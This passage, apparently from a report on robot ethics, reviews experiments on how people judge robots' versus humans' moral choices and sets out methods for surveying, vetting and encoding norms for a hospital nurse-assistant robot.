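Scheutz and Malle report in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* that the other experiment found clearer differences in wrongness and blame. Forty-nine percent of people said it was wrong for the repairman to switch the train, and 13 percent said it was wrong for the robot. For doing nothing, the figures were 15 percent for the repairman and 30 percent for the robot. On a scale from 0 to 100, people gave the repairman 60 points of blame for switching and 12 for doing nothing, and gave the robot 40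 and 29. Malle and colleagues concluded that people expect a robot, more than a human, to sacrifice one person for the good of many.

The difference in judged wrongness between the robot and the repairman, which would have been the best sign of a different norm, did not appear again in Scheutz and Malle's follow-up with 199 people. They changed the story so that hitting the single miner slowed the train, which made his death a means of saving the others. In this version, 36 percent called it wrong to switch the train and 16 percent called it wrong to do nothing, with no difference between the robot and the repairman. Blame did not differ either. The new story also put more stress on the lives saved, which may explain part of the result.

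The robot's appearance might matter too. In *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (2016), Malle and Scheutz illustrated the story with drawings of a human, a mechanical robot, a humanoid robot or a stationary AI system. In the first of three experiments, with 633 people, respondents who read neutral wording blamed the human more for switching the train (47.9) than for doing nothing (27.8), but blamed the mechanical robot slightly more for doing nothing (31.4) than for switching (24.0). The pattern for the humanoid robot resembled the human's.

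This is weak evidence that a robot's appearance matters. The direct comparison between the two robots was not statistically significant (p = 0.11), and a second experiment with 941 people did not reproduce the difference between the mechanical robot and the human. That difference reappeared in a third experiment with 423 people, but only weakly when the story came with drawings (p = 0.08). None of the three experiments showed a reliable difference in how often people called the mechanical robot's choices wrong compared with the human's.

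### Japan and the United States

Komatsu and colleagues first tested the mine story on 503 people in Japan. They then ran a second experiment in Japan and the United States at the same time, with 712 people in the Japanese analysis and 422 in the American one. In this version, the agent could stop the train by opening a chute, which would drop a worker to his death. The table shows their results beside those from 2015.

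| Judgment | Sample and story | Robot | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissible to sacrifice one | US, switch (2015) | 73.5% | 65.4% |
| | Japan, switch | 64.7% | 54.8% |
| | US, chute | 54.8% | 56.8% |
| | Japan, chute | 50.6% | 39.7% |
| Blame for doing it | US, switch (2015) | 40 | 60 |
| | Japan, switch | 36.3 | 38.3 |
| | Both countries, chute | 42.4 | 41.2 |
| Blame for not doing it | US, switch (2015) | 29 | 12 |
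| | Japan, switch | 30.4 | 22.0 |
| | Both countries, chute | 23.7 | 14.3 |

The most consistent difference is that people blamed the robot more for doing nothing, which they did in every comparison. Komatsu and colleagues also cite American studies with more than 3,000 people in total, in which the average effect was small (about a quarter of a standard deviation). In unpublished American replications, people applied the same norms to robots and humans, so the extra blame doesn't show that Americans think a robot has a greater duty to act. Komatsu and colleagues suggest that people can easily imagine why a man would hesitate to kill someone, and excuse him for it, but find this harder with a robot.

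Norms in Japan may really differ for humans and robots. Japanese respondents permitted the robot to open the chute more often than the human, whereas Americans made almost no distinction, and this contrast between the countries was just significant (p = 0.04). Komatsu and colleagues had predicted it, reasoning that people in Japan are reluctant to sacrifice someone because they tend to keep the same relationships for life, which would not be a concern for a robot. But the Japanese respondents were students who averaged 21 years old, and the Americans were online workers who averaged almost 37, so age or education could explain some of the contrast.

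### A nurse with orders and a lifeguard with one boat to reach

The nursing experiments come closer to the work of a robot nurse assistant. In *Moral psychology of nursing robots*, Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues used a story set in 2035 in which a patient refuses medication. A doctor has told the nurse, who is either a human or a robot, to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse has information suggesting that the medication isn't absolutely necessary, and either forces it on the patient or respects the refusal. The researchers count 2,150 participants across the four experiments, but their main analyses cover 1,883.

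People rated the nurse's decision on ten statements, including that it was necessary, morally right or inhumane. In all four experiments, they rated forced medication 0.56 to 1.44 points lower on a seven-point scale when a robot did it. When the nurse respected the refusal, they rated the robot and the human about equally. The pattern held whether colleagues considered the nurse competent or incompetent, whether the patient lived or died the next day, and whether the doctor was a human or an AI system.

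This measure is closest to a judgment of wrongness, because people answered after the act and the question was not about blame. It suggests that the norm "do not force medication on a patient" applies to both the human and the robot nurse but is stronger for the robot. On average, people preferred that either nurse refuse the order. For the human nurse, this preference disappeared if the patient died and reversed if the nurse had a reputation for incompetence.

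The same numbers might instead mean that people want robots to be less obedient. Laakasuo and colleagues mention this reading, and a 2019 study by Malle and colleagues gives it some support. In that study, people blamed a human pilot more for disobeying an order to launch a missile strike than for obeying it, but blamed an AI system equally for both. The difference matters for a hospital because a weaker duty to obey would affect every instruction the robot receives, while a stronger ban on force would affect only a few of its actions.

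Before the experiments, Laakasuo and colleagues interviewed 30 residents of Finnish care homes, aged 69 to 97, about the robot version of the story. Many cared more about the patient's loss of control than about who was forcing the medication. Some thought forced medication would be worse from a human, who would know what they were doing. But many said a patient could at least ask a human nurse for reasons, and the nurse could check with the doctor. These answers suggest that a robot should tell the patient who gave an order and why, and offer a way to reach that person. A survey about human nurses might miss this rule, because people take it for granted that a nurse can explain.

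In the trolley stories, one option is always to do nothing, which is a drawback because people may wonder why anyone would build a repair robot that stands by. Sundvall, Drosinou and colleagues avoided this in *Innocence over utilitarianism* by using a lifeguard who must choose between two rescues. Two drunk motorboaters have crashed into a fisherman's boat, and the lifeguard has time to save either the pair or the fisherman. They ran seven experiments with 3,752 people in total and one web survey of about 19,000 people, which asked only about a robot.

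In the first experiment, 216 Finnish speakers approved of the robot's decision about one point more, on a seven-point scale, when it saved the innocent fisherman than when it saved the two drunks. For a human lifeguard, the difference was 0.31 points and not significant. Later experiments varied who was drunk. People most disliked the choice to save one drunk fisherman and let two sober motorboaters drown. English-speaking respondents found this 0.69 points less acceptable from a robot than from a human, and Czech respondents 0.76 points less. When the parties were equally guilty or equally innocent, people objected more to a robot that saved one person instead of two.

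When Sundvall and colleagues combined their experiments, they found that people judged a robot lifeguard more harshly than a human one for saving the guilty party (by 0.29 standard deviations), but not reliably so for saving the innocent one (0.06). People preferred the same choices from both lifeguards. The researchers conclude that the same norms apply to both, but that people judge a robot more harshly for breaking them. They suspect that people expect a machine to decide well because it has no fear or distress to overcome, and that a bad decision makes people question why the robot has the job.

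*Moral Uncanny Valley revisited* (2023) calls this pattern the "asymmetry effect" and describes people as objecting to only some decisions by machines. Experiments on passive euthanasia published in 2025 suggest that the effect depends on how automated the decision is and on the patient's autonomy. Doubts about the AI system's competence and its ability to explain itself accounted for part of the effect.

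People may also object to a machine making the decision at all. Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions* reports nine studies in which people disliked machines making moral decisions in driving, law, medicine and the military, partly because they think machines lack a complete mind. This objection reflects a difference in norms, because it concerns who may decide, and a list of norms written for humans would not include it. A nurse can decide how to respond when a patient refuses medication, but people may want a robot to call the nurse.

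### How far the results reach

A designer needs to know everyday rules, such as whether a robot should announce itself or stay out of the way, but most of these experiments are about life and death. People may well apply the same everyday rules to robots as to other people, but their judgments about a runaway train can't establish that. A dilemma also sets two strong norms against each other, so it could hide a difference in how people apply an ordinary norm to robots and to people, or exaggerate a small one.

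*The Impact of Social Norm Violations on Participants’ Perception of and Trust* (2023) gives some evidence about ordinary behavior. People played a competitive scavenger hunt with a real robot, which cheated and made loud noises with some of them. Those players noticed the violations, and they differed from the others in trust, enjoyment and discomfort. The researchers concluded that people expected the robot to follow social norms. But the experiment had no comparison group in which a human cheated, so it can't show whether people hold robots and humans to the same standard. A game is also very different from a hospital ward.

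In the other experiments, respondents had to imagine the robot, and they didn't all imagine the same one. Komatsu and colleagues showed people six pictures and asked which was closest to the robot they had in mind. Japanese respondents chose some of the more machine-like pictures relatively more often than Americans did. The evidence on human-like robots conflicts. Malle and Scheutz found that people blamed a humanoid robot much as they blamed a human, whereas Sundvall and colleagues found that people judged robots more harshly if they looked human or had human-like intelligence. The two teams used different stories and measures, so a designer can't use either result to predict how people will judge a particular robot.

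Judgments of blame are especially hard to generalize from people to robots. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* cites some studies in which people judged AI systems less harshly than humans and others in which they blamed them as much or more. Some respondents also refuse to blame a robot. In the chute experiment, 18.2 percent of respondents rejected the robot as a target of moral judgment when explaining their blame rating, but only 4.6 percent did so when explaining what was permissible. Most people can therefore say what a robot may do, even if they think blaming one makes no sense.

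These attitudes could change as robots become more familiar. Sundvall and colleagues collected their answers between 2017 and 2021, and few of their respondents had probably met a robot lifeguard. In *Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022), people judged machines more like humans when the machines seemed better able to plan and act, but not when they seemed better able to feel. If working with capable robots has the same effect, the differences in blame may shrink. A hospital should therefore repeat its survey after staff have worked with the robot for a few months.

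### Asking about the person, the robot or both

A designer could ask people only about the human role. Nurses know what they expect of a nurse assistant, and the experiments suggest that most of those norms would also apply to a robot in that role. But the answers would leave out rules about a robot's special abilities and about decisions people want to keep for themselves, and they might understate how strongly people object to a robot using force. Asking only about the robot would cover these topics, but respondents would have to imagine a robot doing a job they have never seen one do, and the designer couldn't tell which answers were specific to robots.

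It is better to ask about both people and robots and compare the answers, at least for actions that could harm or upset someone. The listing task can start with the human role, because people have experience with it. The designer can then turn the listed actions into questions with two versions, one about a nurse assistant and one about the robot, and add actions that only the robot can perform. The robot version should include a photograph or short video of the robot, so that everyone judges the same machine.

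A short questionnaire for the medication delivery might look like this. Each respondent sees either "the nurse assistant" or "this robot" in place of the brackets.

| Question | Answer format | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| [Agent] is bringing medication to a patient whose door is open. Is going in without an announcement required, allowed or forbidden? | One choice, or "not sure" | Norm |
| The patient refuses the medication, and the doctor has ordered it. What should [agent] do? | Free text | Norm, including options the designer missed |
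| Is giving the medication by force required, allowed or forbidden? | One choice, or "not sure" | Norm |
| Suppose [agent] gave it by force. Was that wrong? | Yes or no | Wrongness |
| How much blame does [agent] deserve? Does anyone else deserve blame? | 0 to 100, then free text | Blame |
| Should [agent] make this decision or leave it to someone else? | One choice, then free text | Who may decide |
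| Is there anything a nurse assistant may do here that this robot may not, or the reverse? Why? | Free text, robot version only | Differences the other questions missed |

Participants answer the norm questions before the story reveals what the agent did, so the outcome can't influence their answers. Their answers about blame should not change the list of rules. Those answers are more useful for deciding how the robot should explain or apologize for a mistake, and whom the hospital should name as responsible.

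Each person should answer one complete version before seeing the other, because the order affects their answers. In Scheutz and Malle's follow-up, 14 percent of people who judged the repairman first said it was wrong for him to do nothing, compared with 35 percent of those who judged the robot first. The main comparison should therefore use only each person's answers to their first version. Respondents can complete the other version afterward and explain any answers they changed.

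A single ward has too few people to reveal small differences. The designer would need nearly 400 people per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the percentage who forbid an action. With 30 nurses per version, the difference would have to be about 35 points for the same chance of detection. If the two groups give similar answers, the designer can start from the human rule but can't conclude that the norms are identical. The written explanations may then be more informative than the percentages, especially if several nurses independently give the same reason for treating the robot differently.

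## Deciding which of people's rules to build in

Suppose a hospital survey finds that staff direct questions about care to the family when a patient is over 80, and that they expect a robot to do the same. The practice may be wrong even if the survey is accurate. A norm in Malle's sense requires only that people follow it and demand that others do too, and a bad rule can meet both conditions. To conclude that the robot should follow the practice because staff expect it to, a designer must also assume that robots should do what the people around them expect.

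That premise is often reasonable. Following local norms makes a robot predictable and respects people's say over their own workplace, and customs sometimes contain lessons that nobody can put into words. These reasons are strong for a rule such as keeping to one side of the corridor, where what matters most is that everybody does the same. They are much weaker when a rule burdens people who had no part in making it, such as the 85-year-old whose daughter answers for her. Malle and colleagues describe norms as serving the community as a whole, but they also noted in 2019 that many past communities went extinct with suboptimal systems of norms.

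In 2023 two philosophers, drawing on older work in sociology and political theory, described seven problems with robots that comply with norms. They want roboticists to continue, but to stop assuming that a norm represents good behavior. Bias, habit and mistaken beliefs about one's peers affect the answers people give when asked about norms. Paternalism and majority rule concern who chooses among those answers. The other two problems, outdated norms and changes that the robot itself causes, appear only after the robot starts work.

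### Troubles in the answers themselves

People easily mistake their own group's customs for everyone's. The philosophers imagine a western European company that asks people in the service industry how a robot receptionist should behave. Most of them expect visitors to uncover their faces on entering a workplace, so the robot politely asks every visitor to do so, including Muslim women who cover for religious reasons, even though nobody involved meant to exclude anyone. (The philosophers mention the hijab, but a face veil fits the example better because the hijab usually leaves the face visible.)

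Malle and colleagues would add manuals and interviews to the surveys, but these help with bias only if they bring in views from outside the group. A manual may have the same blind spot as the staff who wrote it. Interviews are more promising if someone invites the visitors whom a rule might trouble and shows them the draft list.

A different problem is that people may keep following a norm out of habit after they have stopped believing in it. The sociologist Allan Johnson called such norms "paths of least resistance". In the philosophers' example, a company's employees sincerely want to treat male and female leaders alike, but they still hear male voices as more authoritative. When asked about a robot, they recommend a male voice for giving instructions and a female one for helping. The listing task seems especially likely to pick up such norms because people have little time to reflect.

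Malle and colleagues partly address this with their training game, in which the robot compares the feedback from all its human teachers, points out inconsistencies and asks for clarification. This may lead people to discuss the biases and contradictions in their own norms. But if every teacher has the same habit, the robot will find no inconsistencies to point out. A designer would have to ask about values separately, for example whether patients over 80 should speak for themselves, and then show the staff both sets of answers.

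The third problem is pluralistic ignorance, in which people go along with a norm they privately dislike because each thinks the others support it. The psychologists Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found this among college students, many of whom were uncomfortable with heavy drinking but believed their peers were not. In the 1970s, Hubert O'Gorman found that white Americans overestimated how many other white Americans favored strict racial segregation.

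Malle and colleagues themselves cite the drinking research when they concede that people can be wrong about how common a norm is. They expect such beliefs to rest mostly on fairly representative observations of behavior. That doesn't solve the problem, because the students could see how much their classmates drank and still misjudged how their classmates felt about it.

A survey can describe a norm correctly despite pluralistic ignorance. Students expected each other to drink, and a listing task would record that expectation, but it would be a mistake to read the list as a record of what people want. A robot that acted on the list would also make the norm look more popular than it is, which could discourage people from admitting their doubts.

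A designer can look for pluralistic ignorance with two questions. Each nurse first says whether the robot should follow a rule, then guesses how many colleagues said yes. If 70 percent say that older patients should answer for themselves but the average guess is 30 percent, the ward has a norm that most of its staff would give up. Researchers can pay people for accurate guesses, but they can't verify the first answer, which people might adjust to look good. Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough tested this two-step method in *Measuring Norms* and found only a small, non-significant bias of that kind. Their exploratory results suggest that this bias matters more when respondents know of a reason to misreport, so a hospital should keep the answers anonymous.

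### How commonness changes the answers

People also judge what others approve of partly by what others do. *People Update Their Injunctive Norm and Moral Beliefs After Receiving Descriptive Norm Information* (Deutchman, Kraft-Todd and colleagues, 2024) reports six studies with 2,671 people. Five of the studies measured how much people changed their minds. Participants rated a behavior, such as talking in a library, cheating on a test or stealing a coworker's lunch, then read that either 20 or 80 percent of the people in the story did it, and rated it again. The table shows the average change in ratings, measured in standard deviations and pooled across the five studies. It covers only negative behaviors, because ratings of the positive ones were already close to the maximum.

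| What people rated | Change after reading "80 percent" | Change after reading "20 percent" |
|---|---|---|
| How far others approve | +0.81 | −0.16 |
| How moral others think it is | +0.47 | −0.11 (not significant) |
| How moral they think it is themselves | +0.007 (not significant) | −0.08 |
| How likely they are to do it | +0.08 | −0.12 |

People greatly changed their estimates of what others approve of but barely changed their own views of what is right. The effect of "20 percent" was smaller, probably because most people already thought these behaviors were uncommon. Commonness also affected perceived approval of harmful acts, though by about six points less on a 100-point scale than for breaches of convention.

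The question "What are you supposed to do here?" is about the community, so respondents may answer it by judging what other people accept. If nurses on a busy ward often enter rooms unannounced, respondents may conclude that nobody minds, and the survey will understate a rule that each of them still believes in. Asking what they personally think is right should give a steadier answer. Designers should also avoid showing respondents earlier survey results before they answer.

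The studies don't show that personal morality is independent of custom. The participants, all recruited on Mechanical Turk, read a single sentence about how common a behavior was, which is far less exposure to custom than a nurse may get from watching colleagues for twenty years.

### Who chooses among the answers

Whoever turns the answers into a list for the robot may use that position to decide what is good for other people, which the philosophers call paternalism. Their mild example is a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, which forces users to observe a norm they never chose. A more serious one is a medical robot that orders patients to diet without consulting them. *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality for Robotic Norm Violation Response* (2022) raises a related worry about "norm policing", in which robots that call out violations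 become tools of surveillance or state oppression.

Much of this objection is about enforcing norms on others. A robot that won't bring water to a patient who swears imposes a norm on the patient, unlike one that simply doesn't swear itself. Designers can therefore have the robot follow the collected rules itself, and require a separate justification, such as preventing injury, before it corrects anyone else. This doesn't settle every case, because a rule against bringing second desserts governs the robot's own conduct but also restricts the patient. Consulting experts wouldn't settle such cases either, because patients may be objecting to experts deciding for them.

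The obvious alternative is to let the users decide, which Malle called "democratic robot learning" in an article published by Brown University (2015). If one person teaches a robot to share and another teaches it to steal, the robot should ask the wider community which teacher is legitimate, because at least a majority of a community's members typically hold its norms.

In Malle's example, the majority happens to be right. The philosophers, following Alexis de Tocqueville and John Stuart Mill, point out that a majority can be wrong and can override everyone else. Most white Americans once supported segregation, for example. A vote of 51 to 49 would give nearly half the users a robot that behaves badly by their standards, and requiring a much larger majority would favor old, unexamined customs. Malle also proposed giving robots an "unwavering prosocial orientation". This might protect a minority,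 but that standard doesn't come from the vote.

Professional codes are more useful against this objection than against paternalism. A hospital's code can forbid discrimination no matter how many of the staff support it. But the code's authority then has to come from the reasons for its rules, because a professional body can be as prejudiced or out of date as the staff on a ward.

### When an average hides two camps

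A designer may not even notice that there is a minority. Suppose nurses rate whether the robot may tell visitors how a patient slept, from −1 (forbidden) to +1 (required). The average weights each camp's rating by its share of the group:

average = share of camp 1 × its rating + share of camp 2 × its rating

If half of the nurses answer +1 and half −1, the average is 0, exactly as if they all thought it was optional.

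The full spread of ratings for each action would reveal this split, but not whether the same people accept different actions. Suppose the robot can announce itself at night by speaking softly or by flashing a light, and half of the patients accept each method. One half may accept only speech and the other half only the light, in which case the robot can ask each patient which they prefer. Or half may accept both methods and the other half neither. The ratings for each action would be the same in both cases.

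The Norm-Drawing Task of Panizza and colleagues addresses this. Respondents draw each view they believe exists in the group, where a view rates every available action as appropriate, inappropriate or neither. They then divide 100 imaginary people among the views. Their chance of a bonus depends on how closely their guesses match the average of everyone else's:

overlap = sum, over all views, of the smaller of the two shares

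Someone who divides two views 70 to 30 when the average is 50 to 50 has an overlap of 50 + 30 = 80, which gives an 80 percent chance of the bonus. Adding a view that nobody else draws, or leaving out one that others draw, can only lower the chance.

The original study asked 820 Americans about simple games in which one person divides money. Participants drew four to five views on average, and assigned no view more than 41 of the 100 people on average. Yet the average ratings in the simplest game were similar to those from earlier research that assumed a single norm.

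Panizza, Dimant and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring norm pluralism and perceived polarization in US politics*, asked 996 Americans about seven political issues. On immigration, participants who drew the views of Americans in general identified one camp that favored more restrictions, another that favored easier integration and a third that favored both. They expected the first two camps, which resembled the norms of the two parties, to cover only 35 percent of Americans together. A separate group named only the most common norm among Americans, and their averaged answers concealed this disagreement. Grouping people by party didn't remove the disagreement either. On policies against gun violence, Republicans expected about 14 percent of their party to find none of them appropriate and 13 percent to find all of them appropriate.

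The researchers chose these issues because people disagree about them, so people on a ward may disagree far less about rules for its corridors. The task also measures what people believe others think, so it could miss a small group that keeps its views to itself. A hospital should also collect personal opinions and compare them across nurses, patients and relatives.

When a survey finds two camps, it makes sense to return the disagreement to the community, as Malle and colleagues suggest. The discussion may also change people's views. In two experiments reported in *Pluralism Breeds Tolerance* (Panizza, Dimant and colleagues, 2026), people who had to consider that others might think differently condemned and punished violations less. That tolerance would be welcome in a dispute over how loudly a robot should speak, but less so if it made staff readier to excuse a breach of a patient's privacy.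 Discussion also doesn't protect people who are absent or who don't dare to contradict a senior colleague.

### After the robot starts work

Communities often drop norms without warning. Within weeks of the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, many Europeans stopped shaking hands, and a robot that still offered its hand would have seemed inept or even dangerous. Slower changes are harder to recognize. When technology executives began to wear casual clothes to work, an observer couldn't have known whether they were breaking the dress code or changing it. If a robot updates its rules too quickly, it will copy ordinary violations, but if it updates them too slowly, it may reinforce a norm that people are trying to abandon.

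The list is only a starting norm base that people can correct through feedback, which helps most here. But feedback won't correct norms that persist through habit or fear, because nobody will correct a robot for following them. Scheduled reviews with anonymous questions would catch some of these norms.

The last problem is that robots can change norms. The philosophers describe a robot with a nurse's bedside manner but few of a nurse's abilities. Patients have to remember not to ask it for more painkillers, and nurses have to remember not to leave patients alone with it for too long. Both may end up with new duties they dislike, and people may gradually come to accept care from machines as good enough. In a 2019 YouGov survey, more than half of the users of virtual assistants admitted to being rude to them, and some scholars worry that this rudeness will carry over to conversations with people.

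No survey can collect these norms in advance, because they don't exist yet. Later surveys can detect the change but can't show whether it is an improvement, particularly if people have grown used to it. The hospital could decide beforehand what it wants to preserve, such as a daily conversation between each patient and a human nurse, and check whether it still happens.

### Sorting the rules

None of the replies makes a survey sufficient, so somebody has to judge each rule. A panel of staff, patients and an outside expert could use the following procedure:

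1. Write down what the rule is for, who follows it and who bears its cost.
2. Reject it if it breaks the law, or if it treats some people worse for a reason they could not fairly be expected to accept. Ignore how many people support it.
3. Refer it if opinions split into camps, if private opinions differ from what people think their colleagues want, or if nobody has asked those who bear the cost. Send questions of fact to experts, and questions about what people want to the people affected.
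4. Look for situations in which the rule would cause harm or defeat its own purpose, and adopt it with those exceptions.
5. Adopt the remaining rules as they stand, and set a date for reviewing them.

The panel rejects unjust rules early so that they aren't kept just because they are popular. This gives the panel considerable power and again risks paternalism, so the panel should publish its reasons and let anyone on the ward challenge a decision.

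The first of three rules from an invented survey is that the robot must announce itself before entering a patient's room. Nearly all of the nurses and patients want this, and they accurately guess each other's views. The rule is meant to protect patients' privacy and avoid startling them, which suggests some exceptions. The robot should not wake a sleeping patient for a delivery that can wait, it should use a light for a patient who can't hear, and it should go straight in if someone has collapsed. The panel adopts the rule with these exceptions.

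The second rule is that the robot may tell relatives how a patient slept. Half of the nurses consider this a kindness and the other half a breach of confidence, so the average rating makes it look optional when they actually disagree. The panel refers the rule to the hospital's privacy officer, who knows the law, and to the patients, whose information it is. In the meantime, the robot directs relatives to a nurse. If the law permits it, the patients may well prefer that the robot ask each of them whom it can tell. A vote among the nurses would not have produced this option.

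The third rule is to ask the family, rather than the patient, about care if the patient is over 80. Suppose 80 percent of staff support it because it saves time and some older patients are confused. The panel still rejects it, because a clear-headed woman of 85 has no reason to accept that her age should stop her from speaking about her own body. Adding an exception for alert patients would not be enough, since older patients would still have to prove they are alert, which the robot assumes of everyone else. The rule's legitimate purpose is to get reliable answers, and that doesn't require an age limit. Under the replacement rule, the robot asks every patient first and turns to a relative only if the patient wants this or a clinician has found that the patient can't answer. The replacement then goes through the same five steps.

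The panel might easily have missed the problem, because few people would mention the age limit. They would write "talk to the family", which sounds considerate. To find out which patients they mean, the designer could show some respondents a patient of 40 and others a patient of 85, with the same illness and the same daughter at the bedside, and ask who the robot should talk to.

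## Turning the answers into rules a robot can act on

Once a hospital agrees that its robot should announce itself before entering a patient's room, someone has to translate that sentence into a form the robot can use. That form has to record how sure the robot should be that the norm exists, since respondents rarely agree completely, and how much the norm matters, since the robot can't always follow every norm at once. It should also be easy to correct, because the first version will contain mistakes.

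### Belief intervals

Sarathy and colleagues handle uncertainty by attaching a belief interval to each norm:

[α, β] :: context ⟹ D(action)

D is again the type of norm, and α and β are numbers between 0 and 1. The lower number, α, is the evidence's support for the norm. The upper number, β, is 1 minus the support for the opposite. If 60 percent of a robot's evidence indicates that talking is allowed in the library, 10 percent indicates that it isn't, and 30 percent is inconclusive, the interval is [0.6, 0.9].

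The method comes from Dempster-Shafer theory, which was developed in the 1960s and 1970s as a generalization of probability theory. Its main advantage here is that it separates ignorance from disagreement. A robot that knows nothing about talking in libraries has the interval [0, 1], whereas a robot that has asked thousands of people and found them evenly split has an interval close to [0.5, 0.5]. A single probability would likely be 0.5 in both cases. The designer also doesn't have to guess how likely each norm is before anyone answers.

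A belief interval describes how well the evidence supports a norm, not how strongly people insist on it. "Stand aside for visitors in the hallway" might have an interval of [0.95, 1] and still be a mild norm.

### Learning an interval from yes-or-no answers

Sarathy and colleagues' algorithm learns the intervals from the answers people gave in the recognition task:

1. Group the norms that share a context and a type, such as six permissions for the library.
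2. Give each norm the interval [0, 1].
3. Take one respondent's answers, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Six actions allow 2⁶ = 64 possible strings of answers.
4. Work out the belief and plausibility (the lower and upper numbers) that this string gives to each norm. A yes makes both 1, and a no makes both 0.
5. Mix these values with the old ones.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for every respondent, then return the final intervals.

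The mixing step is a weighted average, in which p₁ is the weight of what the robot already believed, p₂ is the weight of the new answer, and the two add up to 1:

new α = p₁ × old α + p₂ × answer

new β = p₁ × old β + p₂ × answer

The table follows one norm through four answers, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1.

| Answer | α | β | Width | Center |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| yes | 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
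| yes | 0.19 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.595 |
| yes | 0.271 | 1 | 0.729 | 0.636 |
| no | 0.244 | 0.9 | 0.656 | 0.572 |

Each answer, yes or no, shrinks the width by a tenth, so the width depends only on the number of answers. After 30 answers, it is about 0.04. The center reflects agreement, because it moves up with each yes and down with each no. It moves slowly at first because the starting interval still has most of the weight, so it is only 0.57 even though three of the four people said yes.

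Fixed weights also give later answers more influence. The newest answer has a weight of 0.1 and the one before it 0.09, while the first of 30 has a weight of less than 0.005. If 15 people say yes and then 15 say no, the robot ends with [0.16, 0.21] and concludes that the action is not allowed. If the same people answer in the opposite order, it ends with [0.79, 0.84] and concludes that the action is allowed. Both intervals are narrow, so the designer can't tell from them that the respondents were evenly split.

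The order in which people take a survey is irrelevant, so a designer should reduce p₂ as the answers accumulate. If the nth answer has a weight of 1/(n + 1), three yeses and a no give [0.6, 0.8] in any order. Fixed weights make more sense after the robot starts work, when recent evidence may show that a norm has changed. Sarathy and colleagues leave the choice of weights open. They ran the algorithm through the data many times in random order and got results similar to those of a single pass.

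### Two tests of the algorithm

Sarathy and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 people's answers about six actions in the library and six on the jogging path. Running, sitting, walking and washing hands appeared in both sets, so the algorithm had to distinguish the two places. It learned that running is fine on the path but not in the library. The intervals narrowed toward the share of people who had said yes.

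This result is modest because the researchers compared the intervals with the average of the same answers the algorithm had learned from. That average can be calculated without the algorithm, and the test doesn't show how well the intervals predict other people's answers. The method should be more useful when a robot has to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a librarian's instruction, a sign and visitors' behavior, and give more weight to reliable sources. But in this format a person's behavior counts as an endorsement, so a student eating under a "no food" sign would be evidence that eating is allowed.

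The second test comes from *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, by Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle. Two simulated agents observe people while moving from a library into a boardroom. One always knows which room it is in. The other is unsure near the threshold, so it counts what it observes there as evidence about both rooms.

| Permission | People who said yes | Agent sure of its location | Agent unsure at the threshold |
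|---|---|---|---|
| Talking in the library | 42% | [0.27, 0.64] | [0.57, 0.78] |
| Talking in the boardroom | 100% | [0.62, 1.00] | [0.69, 0.91] |
| Walking in the library | 91% | [0.57, 0.94] | [0.45, 0.67] |
| Walking in the boardroom | 32% | [0.21, 0.57] | [0.33, 0.55] |
| Drinking in the library | no data | [0, 1] | [0.29, 0.89] |

The unsure agent has narrower intervals because it used some observations twice, yet all four of its intervals for talking and walking miss the true share. It also produces an estimate for drinking in the library, based entirely on observations from the boardroom. A narrow interval therefore shows that the robot has a lot of evidence, but not that it assigned the evidence to the right place. A hospital robot that confuses the hallway with the patient's room could grow more confident in the wrong rules.

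The agent that knows its location has a milder problem. Everyone said that talking is allowed in the boardroom, but the interval for that permission has a center of only 0.81. A robot programmed to accept only norms with a center of at least 0.9 would reject this unanimous permission because too few people had been asked.

### A table of contexts, actions and strengths

Malle and colleagues store the starting norm base as a table with a strength for each combination of context and action, on the scale from −1 (strongly forbidden) to +1 (strongly required). Part of a nurse assistant's table might look like this, with mostly invented values:

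| Action | Hallway | Patient's room, patient alone | Patient's room, doctor talking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce yourself | – | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Interrupt a conversation | −0.2 | – | −0.5 |
| Be efficient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each column is the norm set for one context. When the robot recognizes the context, it loads that column and ignores the others. An empty cell means that the action is irrelevant in that context, which is one possible assumption about unlisted actions.

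The robot also needs a way to plan. Engineers often use a Markov decision process, which lists the states the robot can be in, the actions it can take, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and the reward for each transition. The robot then looks for the plan with the highest total reward. If the only reward is for delivering the medication, the robot will take the quickest route and ignore everything that happens along it. Malle and colleagues call such a robot selfish because it acts as if the end justifies any means.

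Norms attach value to the action itself. Polite and blunt messages may deliver the same information, but people expect the polite one. A designer could try to capture this by rewarding the robot when the recipient is happy, but the robot would then have to estimate how people feel. A robot that follows a politeness norm doesn't need that estimate, because the designer assumes the community has reasons for the norm.

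Malle and colleagues therefore have the robot pay a cost for each norm it breaks and choose the plan with the lowest total:

cost of a plan = sum of the strengths of the norms it breaks, ignoring minus signs

An earlier version of the idea appears in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2017). In it, the robot decides at every step whether to keep or suspend each norm, and each suspension incurs a penalty proportional to the norm's weight.

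The robot gets no reward for complying. At any moment it is obeying countless prohibitions, such as rules against crashing into particular objects, and a reward for each would add up without limit. Rewarding it for following prescriptions could also have odd effects, such as a robot repeatedly leaving the room and coming back to collect more points for announcing itself.

### One delivery, planned twice

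Suppose the robot arrives with Ms. Jones's medication while a doctor is talking to her. The norms then have the strengths listed in the last column of the table. Malle and colleagues suggest 0.3 for efficiency as an example of a mild prescription. If the medication is urgent, the robot uses a different norm set, in which efficiency has a strength of 0.9.

| Plan | Norm it breaks | Cost, routine delivery | Cost, urgent delivery |
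|---|---|---|---|
| Slip in without a word | Announce yourself | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Announce itself and go in at once | Don't interrupt | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Wait until the doctor finishes, then announce itself | Be efficient | **0.3** | 0.9 |

The robot waits to deliver routine medication but interrupts to deliver urgent medication. Treating efficiency as a norm lets the robot compare speed with politeness on one scale. Malle and colleagues prefer this to measuring both in units of reward, because the energy a robot saves is easy to measure but the benefit of politeness is hard to quantify.

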